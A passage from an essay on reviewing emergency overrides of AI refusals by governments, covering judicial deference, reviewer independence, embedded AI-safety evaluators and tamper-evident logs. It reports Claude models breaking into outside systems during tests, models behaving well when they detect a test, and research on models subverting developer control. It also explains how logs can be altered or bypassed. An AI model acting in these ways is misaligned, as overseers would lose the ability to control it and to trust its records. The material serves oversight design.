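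The pandemic produced very different results. In *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration*, LeClercq (2023) studied 51 lower-court decisions on federal pandemic measures between September 2020 and July 2021. Judges blocked the measure, at least temporarily, in nearly 63 per cent of these cases. For example, they stopped the Department of Labor from suspending immigrant workers' visas and the Small Business Administration from denying pandemic loans to people whose businesses had declared bankruptcy. LeClercq argues that deference made little sense in these cases because agencies were often carrying out the president's wishes rather than using their own expertise.

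Most of the measures came from the first Trump administration, so the judges may have distrusted that president more than emergency powers in general. LeClercq doubts this, partly because courts also ruled against the Biden administration. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked that administration's rule that large employers must require workers either to be vaccinated or to wear masks and be tested. But LeClercq accepts that a minority of the pandemic rulings rested on ideology.

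We can't directly compare 63 per cent with 15 per cent, since the figures come from different levels of court and different kinds of emergency. We also don't know how many of the challenged measures deserved to fail. Still, judges ruled against the government during a deadly emergency, so "institutionally impossible" cannot be right for emergencies in general.

Vermeule might not object. *From Executive to Administration* (2008), a blog post about his article written before it was published, quotes him as limiting the article to national security, though it notes that he also used environmental examples. History supports him on national security. *Judicial Review in Times of Emergency* concludes that American courts have deferred more often than not when reviewing government actions in wars and emergencies. Donohue is more hopeful, and finds that courts have narrowed the foreign affairs exception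 and recently become less willing to defer on matters that touch national security. The ministry's adviser cites an attack on the power grid, which is the kind of claim judges have been most reluctant to question.

### The good-cause exception in practice

Between 2003 and 2010, agencies mostly used good cause and other exceptions to full notice and comment to pay people on time. Law & Liberty's *State of Emergency* tried to check whether agencies use good cause mostly in emergencies, using figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules under these exceptions. Of 123 such major rules, the Department of Homeland Security issued only six, and the financial crisis accounted for about a dozen. Most set payments, such as Medicare fees for doctors or aid to farmers.

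The pandemic caused a surge in major interim final rules, which take effect before the public can comment. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies cited good cause for about 71 per cent of those it reviewed. Including a few similar rules, the review covered five from 2019, 45 from 2020, 24 from 2021 and two from 2022, so agencies did not make a habit of skipping comments after the pandemic.

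Agencies that skip public comment before issuing a rule often invite it afterwards, which is a mild form of after-the-fact review. In 2012 GAO found that agencies had done this for 63 per cent of major rules issued without a proposal, and that they frequently amended or finalised rules in response. The share has since risen. An agency reviewing its own work has good reason to leave it alone, so even a few amendments suggest that such reviews can be more than a formality.

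However, a later review can become an excuse for dropping the conditions on acting first. *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, discusses the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Little Sisters of the Poor*. The Court suggested that an interim final rule meets all the requirements of notice and comment, so the agency need not show good cause. If the same reasoning applied to AI overrides, the adviser would not have to cite an attack on the grid, because a review within 30 days would make the override proper.

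Governments can also decide in advance that they have good cause. In 2025 a White House memo directed agencies to repeal regulations "without notice and comment", and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, reports that the memo pointed them to the good-cause exemption. Minovi (2025), in *Access Denied*, counted 182 rules that bypassed public comment in the administration's first six months, out of roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies. That is about 30 per cent, lower than the GAO figures for 2003 to 2010, although the two counts cover different agencies. The number alone doesn't show abuse. The memo is more worrying, because the statute requires each agency to make a finding about its own rule, and the White House had already suggested what that finding should be.

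### Mending the holes

In *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, Criddle (2010) complains that Vermeule accepts these gaps as inevitable instead of criticising them. Criddle wants to mend them. LeClercq cites the article for its account of why judicial review matters during emergencies.

Congress has already made one such repair in national security law. The secretary of state can designate a group as a foreign terrorist organisation, and the Treasury can then block its accounts. Donohue points out that when a group challenges its designation, a court must set it aside if it is arbitrary, or if neither the ordinary record nor the classified information given to the court substantially supports it. So Congress can let courts overturn a security decision and see the classified information behind it. Vermeule could still object that "arbitrary" and "substantial" are adjustable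 parameters, which a timid judge will interpret in the government's favour.

Courts sometimes correct flawed procedures as well. In 2014 a federal judge held that the government's procedure for getting off the No Fly List, which bars suspected terrorists from aircraft, violated the Administrative Procedure Act, and the government then introduced a new one. This is a small victory, but it happened in national security, where Vermeule's argument should be strongest.

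A more ambitious reform would leave reviewers less to adjust. *Clarity Before Crisis* (Menon, 2026) argues that judicial review of emergency powers in financial regulation is no substitute for well-designed statutes. It recommends that Congress define the facts that trigger a power, limit the tools that come with it, and require openness from the moment officials use it.

In the ministry's case, the limit on tools would probably help most. Suppose the law allowed an emergency override to unlock help with repairing the grid, but never lists of people. The 1,900 names would then be enough to show that the ministry had broken the law, and the reviewer would not have to assess any intelligence about the attack. Even a timid reviewer would find that hard to excuse. The drawback is that in some unforeseen emergency the ministry might need a list of people and be unable to get one. Vermeule would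 expect legislators to worry about that case and add an exception.

### Breaking the law openly

Bradley (2013), in *Emergency Power and Two-Tiered Legality*, distinguishes three approaches to the law in an emergency. A strict approach holds the president to the normal law, while an accommodation approach interprets the law more generously. Oren Gross's extra-legal measures model takes the third, extralegal approach. Gross accepts that officials will sometimes do what the law forbids, but doesn't want the law to bend to allow it.

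Under this model, an official may break the law if they think a disaster requires it, but must admit it publicly. The public then decides whether to approve. A legislature can pass an act of indemnity, which shields the official from lawsuits and prosecution, or a president can grant a pardon. If nobody forgives the official, the ordinary penalties apply. Gross, as LeClercq quotes him, believes that democracies "tend to race to the bottom" on rights in a grave crisis. He also fears that if judges stretch the law for an emergency, the change will last, whereas an open breach leaves the law as it was. Since officials cannot be sure of forgiveness, they should break the law only when they think the need is worth the risk.

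Dyzenhaus objects that if legislatures repeatedly forgive officials after crises, later officials will come to expect indemnity, and the prospect of judgement will stop deterring them. They would then have, in practice, a power that no statute grants or limits. The legislature is also a poor judge, because its members probably shared the official's fear and may belong to the same party.

This objection is strong, though less so when the official's opponents might be in power by the time of the decision. The ministry's protest organisers are in the worst position, because the parliament that decides whether to forgive the adviser may be full of the people they were protesting against.

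AI rules create a further difficulty for Gross. An official can disobey a statute on the spot, but lifting a trained refusal requires a second model or an override mode, and whoever built it has already decided to allow exceptions. The open breach then becomes more like Bradley's accommodation approach, with an exception prepared in advance.

A contract term is easier to break openly. If the model did not refuse, the Pentagon could have used Claude during a missile attack in breach of Anthropic's terms, announced the breach, and defended its decision later. That would have addressed Michael's worry that there would be no time to call.

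### When the action is an AI system's

Vermeule's point about foresight applies to AI at least as well as to statutes. Michael makes much the same point in complaining that nobody could predict every military use of AI over the next 20 years. The standards for overrides will also be elastic, since any general rule will need a word like "imminent" or "necessary".

His point about information covers two things that should be considered separately. The ministry knows more than the reviewer about the threat to the grid and about its own response. When officials compile a list by hand, the reviewer may have to rely on their account of how they did it. When an AI system compiles the list, the requests and answers can show what happened if someone has kept them, but they won't show whether anyone was planning an attack.

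A complete record is of little use if nobody can read it all. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that complexity has long led courts to defer to agencies, and quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during an emissions case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." American law responded by requiring records and reasons, but these requirements also became a burden. A recent revision of an air quality standard changed one number, yet took three years and drew 700,000 comments.

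Caputo thinks AI could let courts, legislatures and the public query large records with much less effort. This would make government "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand why it made a decision and who was responsible. A reviewer could have a model sort the ministry's 412 requests by subject and pick out every name with no recorded connection to the grid. That would weaken Vermeule's worry about delay, and an honest reviewer would no longer have an excuse for reading only the memo.

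Caputo also proposes three changes to the law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests and versions. An important enough change to a system would count as a change to the rule it applies and require a new procedure. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had audited its systems properly, instead of on its expertise.

The dossier would help a reviewer establish which version of the ministry's system was running and when the refusal was off. Lifting the refusal should arguably require a new procedure, though the ministry would most want to skip that procedure in an emergency. Deferring to audits is riskier. Caputo means audits of quality, fairness and accuracy, and the ministry's system might pass on accuracy by naming the right 1,900 people. The reviewer has to ask whether the system should have named anyone, and a court that deferred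 to the audit might never reach that question.

Caputo states that scrutability is only a precondition for accountability. In Vermeule's account, judges defer partly because they fear being wrong about a threat, and a better summary of the logs will not reduce that fear. A reviewer can therefore know exactly what the ministry did and still be unwilling to rule against it.

That willingness depends partly on what the government can do to the reviewer. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. If Congress now created an agency to review AI overrides, the president could probably dismiss its heads.

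## Independence of the reviewer

A president who can dismiss the head of a review agency can influence its findings, but a government can also control a reviewer whom it cannot dismiss. Suppose a judge with life tenure reviews a ministry's emergency overrides. The ministry might still choose which overrides the judge hears about, hand over only the requests that look respectable, and classify the judgment so that the public cannot read it.

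To assess a reviewer's independence, it helps to check separately who appoints, pays and can dismiss them, who decides whether a review starts, and who controls what they publish. The reviewer may also depend on the body under review for the facts, or for the AI tools that sort through them. In the ministry example, the override triggers the review, so the ministry cannot stop one from starting.

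A reviewer whose staff are independent of a company can still need the company's permission to test its products. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, so no AI company pays its staff or can dismiss them. Yet according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing, although it had let the institute test Mythos 5. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since it had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after Claude reached real systems during testing, but the company, not the institute, made the decision.

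### The dismissals of 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit and investigate US government departments from within. He gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons that the law requires before a president removes an inspector general. Among those dismissed was Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office would be an obvious choice to review an emergency override of a military AI system.

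Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes held that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors, because he could send Congress the notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule still gives Congress time to object and puts the president's reasons on record, but it does little to protect an inspector who is deciding whether to publish an unwelcome report.

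The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the government's counter-terrorism programmes, has five seats and needs three members to do official business. Trump removed its three Democratic members the same month, leaving a single Republican. The board still existed but could no longer adopt a report.

Two of the three sued. The statute does not say when a president may remove a member, but in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton inferred some protection from the board's purpose, because members could hardly oversee the president's agencies if the president could dismiss them at will. An appeals court put the order on hold while the government appealed. The *Slaughter* ruling of 2026 makes Walton's reasoning much harder to sustain, because the Supreme Court refused to protect some officials even where Congress had explicitly protected them.

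Trump dismissed these people in groups within days of the inauguration, so the dismissals do not show a president punishing a particular finding. Reviewers can still learn from them that their jobs may depend on a politician whom their findings embarrass, for example if an inspector concludes that the ministry's adviser invented the attack on the grid.

An American designer might therefore put the review outside the executive branch. Federal judges serve for life, and Britain already uses senior judges, called judicial commissioners, to check surveillance warrants. The head of GAO, Congress's auditor, serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot simply dismiss them. However, the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so GAO could investigate an override and report on it, but Congress probably could not let it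 order the ministry to delete the names.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A body that hires its own reviewer doesn't need to dismiss one, because it can hire somebody else the next year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how much damage this does and whether different rules can fix it.

The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Researchers had independent teams repeat the measurements and found that the audits were largely unreliable. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

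The researchers then randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new scheme that ran for two years. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid every auditor the same fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning the auditors which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated measurements.

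Auditors under the new scheme were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some of them were also auditing plants under the old rules at the same time, and they were more honest under the new ones. This suggests that the old system made auditors dishonest, and that the new scheme did not work merely by attracting more honest ones.

The plants' emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because they had most to fear from a regulator who knew their true emissions. Since the researchers introduced the changes together, we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment or the back-checks would achieve alone.

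Back-checks would be easy to copy in a review of AI overrides. A second reviewer could reread a random fifth of the ministry's 412 requests, about 82 of them, and see whether the first reviewer had described them honestly. But the second reviewer could not check the claim about the grid this way, because an attack that never happened, unlike a chimney that is still smoking when the second team arrives, leaves nothing to measure again.

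Random assignment needs a large pool of reviewers. Gujarat had many auditors and hundreds of plants, but only a few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and only a few companies build them. An evaluator assigned to Anthropic this year may well be assigned to it again next year. A lottery could work more easily for override reviews, which require less knowledge of how models work and so could use judges and security-cleared lawyers, who outnumber AI evaluators.

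Central payment has a worse problem when the reviewer is examining a ministry. The state could run the scheme in Gujarat because the factories were under review. Here the state itself is under review, so if a central government fund paid the reviewer, the ministry's colleagues would be providing the money. It would have to come instead from a court's budget or from a parliament that the government cannot easily pressure.

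AI companies generally do not pay these outside evaluators, unlike the factories in Gujarat, which paid their auditors. METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, is funded by donations, though companies have let it access and use models for free. The pressure on evaluators comes instead from their need for access, since a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back, whereas Gujarat's factories were required to have an audit.

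### The terms for outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. The arrangements that followed deal with AI model safety and none covers emergency overrides, but the parties had to settle many of the same points.

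Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

Anthropic has given up its power to block what METR publishes about the safety of Claude (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors also write their own reports, but two clauses work like partial vetoes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot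 publish results about such models. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive information, and OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator is there to see. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This limit is useful, but a company can usually find another reason to redact the finding.

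If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, the dispute goes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report. Transluce and Apollo can each tell the public if redactions affected their conclusions. This right may be the most worth copying for a review of an override, because much of the evidence will be secret and the public will need some way to tell whether redactions were necessary or just convenient.

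OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that somebody could exploit before the company fixes it. A delay would be more harmful in the ministry's case, because a report is much less useful if it arrives after an election or after the police have visited everyone on the list.

The two companies differ most in the scope they give reviewers. Anthropic lets METR's team use its internal systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk staff, while OpenAI gives each assessor a defined job. METR examines OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to look at a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish a list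 of what it requested and received. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control.

Transluce states that its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists but thinks it falls short of that promise. He describes Goodfire's part, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as close to contract work.

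A narrow scope would be dangerous for an override review. If the ministry could limit the reviewer to one day out of the three, or to requests about the power grid, the reviewer could do an honest job and never come across the protest organisers. A narrow scope is still a reasonable way to start a research project, where a fixed task may produce a better report than six people exploring a large company without one.

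OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who work on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any government would insist on something similar for people who read secret files. The ministry could use a security check to reject a critic, so another body should carry it out.

These terms are still much better than the ones METR started with. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. But all the newer rights come from agreements, and Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Withdrawing access would make a company look bad, which may be enough to deter it in ordinary times but is a weaker safeguard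 when METR has found something terrible.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Five days after Anthropic announced the new terms, METR published a review it had written under the old ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions.

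Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. The METR reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

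So even a fairly light review, based on one confidential document, gave the public information that the company's own publication had not. But reviewers who have only the company's account of its monitoring cannot find a failure that the company missed or left out. Readers also cannot know whether the veto, which Anthropic never used, led the reviewers to write more gently.

METR had much more information for its next review because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

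*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it added that a figure above two was plausible overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody outside Anthropic could have made that correction without access to the private report. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence, although METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

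An earlier review gives some reason to think that METR doesn't agree with Anthropic automatically. It has now accepted the company's main conclusion several times, which might look like the ministry's board clearing every override. But when METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case in May that its models could not yet automate research, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

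### Facts and tools from the body under review

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. In August, while preparing records to send to METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

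Preparing the files for the outside reviewer exposed the gap before the reviewer had read any of them, which is one reason to make officials hand over records even to a busy reviewer. The gap also shows how a reviewer can go wrong without anyone lying. If METR had relied on the July search, it would have examined three incidents and had no reason to suspect another.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No human team could read 9.2 million records, so a company has to use some AI system, but here a Claude model was looking for misconduct by Claude models. If the models share a blind spot, or if one tends to excuse what another has done, the search could miss the same kind of incident every time. Finding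 the four known incidents again offers some reassurance, but less about kinds of incidents that nobody has noticed before. Anthropic also had Claude review its August assessment of misalignment risk, according to the contents of the company's *Risk Report* (2026).

The ministry's reviewer would face this problem on a smaller scale. Caputo's idea of using a model to sort the requests is good, but a model supplied by the ministry may be the same system that compiled the list. A person could read 412 requests in a few days. With 400,000, the reviewer would need a model from another supplier, running on a computer that the ministry does not control, and would still want to read a random sample by hand.

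### Expertise and distance

People outside an AI company may lack the expertise to review it, and those who have that expertise tend to know people who work there. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under the rules for financial auditors, who generally cannot audit somebody they have lived with or dated. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a related criticism, that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about dangerous AI.

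A friend at Anthropic might make an evaluator too lenient, while a belief that AI is very dangerous might make the same evaluator too harsh. Replacing these evaluators with people from outside the field would solve both problems but create a worse one, because someone who had never seen a model behave well because it detected signs of a test would be easy to fool.

One answer is to use two reviewers with different weaknesses. For its first risk report of this kind, in 2025, Anthropic asked an internal team that specialises in stress-testing to write a critique, and gave METR an unredacted copy and the right to question staff across the company. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* reports that both reviewers disputed some details but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic also showed both reviewers its planned cuts to the public version and asked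 whether they were appropriate.

The insiders knew where to look and the outsiders could speak freely, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either opinion alone. It is weaker evidence than two fully separate opinions, because both teams relied on information from the same company. Embedding tries to combine inside knowledge and outside independence in one team by giving outsiders an insider's view. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model will miss dangers that arise earlier, while the company is still training it or using it internally. But embedded outsiders can start to see things the company's way, as bank supervisors can after years in the same bank. Short postings reduce that risk but sacrifice some of the expertise.

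In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for relying less on any evaluator's judgement. She points out that auditors have no agreed standard to apply, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish more of the evidence, which would let outside critics check the reasoning.

Publishing the evidence would be a poor fit for an override, because the ministry's record names 1,900 people and its intelligence about the grid may really be secret. But the reviewer of an override also needs expertise that is easier to find than the expertise METR needs. Deciding whether a model is secretly misaligned is an unsolved scientific problem, while judges regularly decide questions like whether a request for the organisers of a march had anything to do with a power station. To assess the threat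 itself, the reviewer would need help from someone who knows intelligence work, and Britain's SIAC already combines legal and security expertise in one tribunal. A judge could sit with a retired intelligence analyst and an engineer from outside the ministry, and question the ministry's staff without letting them draft the findings. The panel would need the right to see the requests themselves, because it could do little with only a memo and a summary.

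## Access to logs and other evidence

A panel cannot judge the override from the ministry's requests alone, even if it can read all of them. Suppose the ministry asked for a list of everyone who organised a march in the capital last spring. That request looks damning unless the ministry had received a report that morning that some of the organisers had been photographing a substation. To decide whether the override was necessary, the panel has to compare what the ministry asked with what the ministry knew at the time, and then find out what it did with the answers.

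### What the override record should contain

The record should start with the order, including who lifted the refusal, when, for how long, for what purpose and under what legal power. Software captures only part of this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or who is responsible for it. The ministry's log might show that the adviser's account switched off the refusal at 9.14 pm, but a reviewer would still not know whether the adviser had the power to do that or whether the minister had asked for it.

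Governments do not always publish such orders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. The order restricted models instead of lifting their rules, but a reviewer would need the text of either kind of order.

When the ministry lifts the refusal, it should also record the facts it is relying on and attach the intelligence. Otherwise the adviser can spend the next month looking for a threat that fits the list. A plot against the railway discovered in the third week may make the override look wise, even though nobody knew about it when the adviser acted.

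Reviewers also need records of the requests, the system's answers and its actions, such as searching a police database or sending a message. Requests the system refused before the override are useful too. If nobody had asked the system for help protecting the grid before overriding it, the ministry can hardly argue that it had tried everything else.

The last part of the record is how the results were later used, which the AI system's own log will usually not show. The names may have gone to the engineers who guard the substations, the police, or the ruling party's campaign office. Where they went may be the best evidence of why the ministry wanted them, but it is also the part of the record that the ministry can most easily withhold.

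Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments for their rules on stopping AI systems and found that none fully specifies what people must preserve when they stop one, so designers of such a record have little to copy.

A record also needs four properties, and it can have some without the others. It must be complete, with an entry for everything relevant, and those entries must be unaltered. The reviewer must be able to understand it, and someone must disclose it to the reviewer. The evidence that the government withheld in *Korematsu* may have been complete, unaltered and clear, but the justices never saw it. A ministry could also disclose a full log written in internal codes that the reviewer cannot interpret, or an unaltered log with no entries for the night under review.

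### How a log can reveal tampering

Cryptography is most useful for showing that a log is unaltered. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, finding a second text with the same fingerprint is impractical.

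When the ministry's first request arrives, the logging software writes entry 1 and calculates its fingerprint. It calculates the second fingerprint from entry 2 and the first fingerprint, and continues this way, so each fingerprint depends on every entry up to that point. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function, the nth fingerprint is hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ).

Suppose an official changes "march organisers" to "grid contractors" in entry 200. Fingerprint 200 no longer matches the entry. If the official corrects that fingerprint, fingerprint 201 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting entry 200 also causes a mismatch. However, a computer can recalculate all the later fingerprints in a fraction of a second, and the forged chain will then be consistent.

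To prevent this, the ministry has to give the fingerprints to an outside witness as it goes along. Suppose a court clerk receives the latest one every hour for the 72 hours of the override. The clerk learns almost nothing about the requests, because nobody can turn a fingerprint back into text. The software should add a random number to each entry, or someone could guess a short entry and test the guess against its fingerprint. A month later, the reviewer recalculates the chain from the ministry's log and compares it with the clerk's 72 fingerprints. If the first 29 match and the thirtieth does not, somebody has altered the entries for the thirtieth hour. If somebody has cut off the end of the log, the clerk will have fingerprints for entries that no longer exist.

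An official could still rewrite the latest entries before the next fingerprint goes out, so the ministry should send fingerprints often. A mismatch shows only that something changed. To find out what the original entry contained, the reviewer needs a copy that someone else has kept.

The chain cannot help detect a request that never reached the log. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) states that technology alone cannot make a log correspond to events in the world. If an engineer sets up a second connection to the AI system that bypasses the logging software, requests sent through it will leave no visible gap in the log, and every fingerprint will still match.

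### Fourteen missing requests

The best way to find an omission is to compare the log with a record that someone else kept for a different reason. Suppose the ministry's log has 398 entries and all 72 fingerprints match. The AI system's supplier runs a separate meter for billing, which counted 412 requests. Fourteen requests, about 3.4 per cent of the total, are unexplained.

The 14 extra requests may have an innocent explanation. If a request timed out and the software sent it again, the meter might have counted two requests and the log one. The meter's clock and the log's clock might also have differed on when the 72 hours began. The reviewer can check both explanations if the meter recorded times. Repeated requests would come in pairs a few seconds apart, and a clock error would put all the extra requests at the beginning or end of the period. Neither explanation fits if the 14 came together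 between two and three in the morning on the second night.

The meter holds no text, so the reviewer cannot use it to learn what the 14 requests asked for. The reviewer can, however, compare the log with the ministry's list. Suppose the 398 answers in the log contain only 1,640 of the 1,900 names. If the other 260 came from the missing requests, those requests produced between 18 and 19 names each on average, compared with about four for the rest. Officials might instead have added the 260 names by hand, but the reviewer could ask them where those names came from.

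Even a gap of 3.4 per cent can matter, because somebody who hides requests chooses which ones to hide. The reviewer should therefore not assume that the missing 14 requests resemble the other 398, and the ministry should have to explain them.

This method needs a second record-keeper who has no reason to make the numbers agree. A ministry that runs the model on its own computers may have no outside supplier measuring its usage. Even if the records matched perfectly, staff could still have sent their worst requests to a different AI system.

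### Secret orders on a public ledger

The ministry may object that it cannot let outsiders see its orders while people are planning an attack. American courts have a similar problem with surveillance orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. Judges often seal these orders from the public and forbid the companies to tell the users. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies, covering 57,392 accounts.

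Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who dealt with such requests, complained that courts forget about many of the orders they seal. Appeals are rare because the targets do not know about the orders and the companies would rather avoid the legal costs. Smith proposed giving every order a public cover sheet with basic facts such as the suspected crime and the date the seal expires.

Frankle and colleagues designed a system that can prove more than the cover sheet while revealing less. Judges, law enforcement agencies and companies post to a public ledger whose entries nobody can delete. A judge who issues an order posts a cryptographic commitment to it, which hides the order's contents but prevents the judge from later substituting a different order. The judge also posts the date on which the seal on the order expires.

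The agency then asks the company for the data and posts a commitment to its request. It also posts a zero-knowledge argument, a kind of mathematical proof that reveals nothing beyond the fact it proves. For example, the agency might prove that the email address in the request is the one in the judge's order, without revealing the address. The company posts a similar proof that it supplied only the data the order covered. Once the seal expires, the public can ask the court for the order and check it against the commitment.

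This would have hindered a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. No judge would have posted a commitment to the forged orders, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

The courts can also publish totals without sharing the figures behind them. In a simplified version with three appeal courts, a judge who has issued five orders splits the number into three random-looking parts that add up to five, such as 40, −52 and 17, and sends one part to each court. A judge who has issued three orders sends −11, 30 and −16. Each court adds up the parts it has received. The results are 29, −22 and 1, which add up to the total of eight orders. No court learns how many orders either judge issued. The full design uses twelve appeal courts and can compute more complex statistics, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than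 ten times.

The commitment is probably the most useful piece for an AI override. Within minutes of lifting the refusal, the ministry could post a commitment to the adviser's order and the supporting intelligence. The adviser could not then improve the reasons later, and outsiders would know that an order existed and could ask about it. Frankle and colleagues accept that even this can reveal too much, since criminals in a quiet district might notice that a local judge had approved some surveillance. A ministry could avoid this by posting a commitment every day, which would be empty on most days.

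The design works less well where one body does everything. If a law enforcement agency leaves a request off the ledger, the company will notice and can tell the judge. If the agency and the company collude, the ledger won't show the request, and Frankle and colleagues have to rely on judges to check the ledger when the data is used as evidence in court. A ministry that runs its own AI system has no company watching it, and it may never take its list to court.

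The proofs also show only that one secret document is consistent with another. If the adviser's order allowed searches for protest organisers, all 412 requests could have valid proofs. Someone would still have to read the order and the intelligence to decide whether the adviser should have given that order.

### Closed evidence and special advocates

The reviewer of a security override will have to read much of this material in secret. If only the government's lawyers appear before the judge, nobody argues the other side. Britain addresses this problem with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who speak for the absent detainee at the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC).

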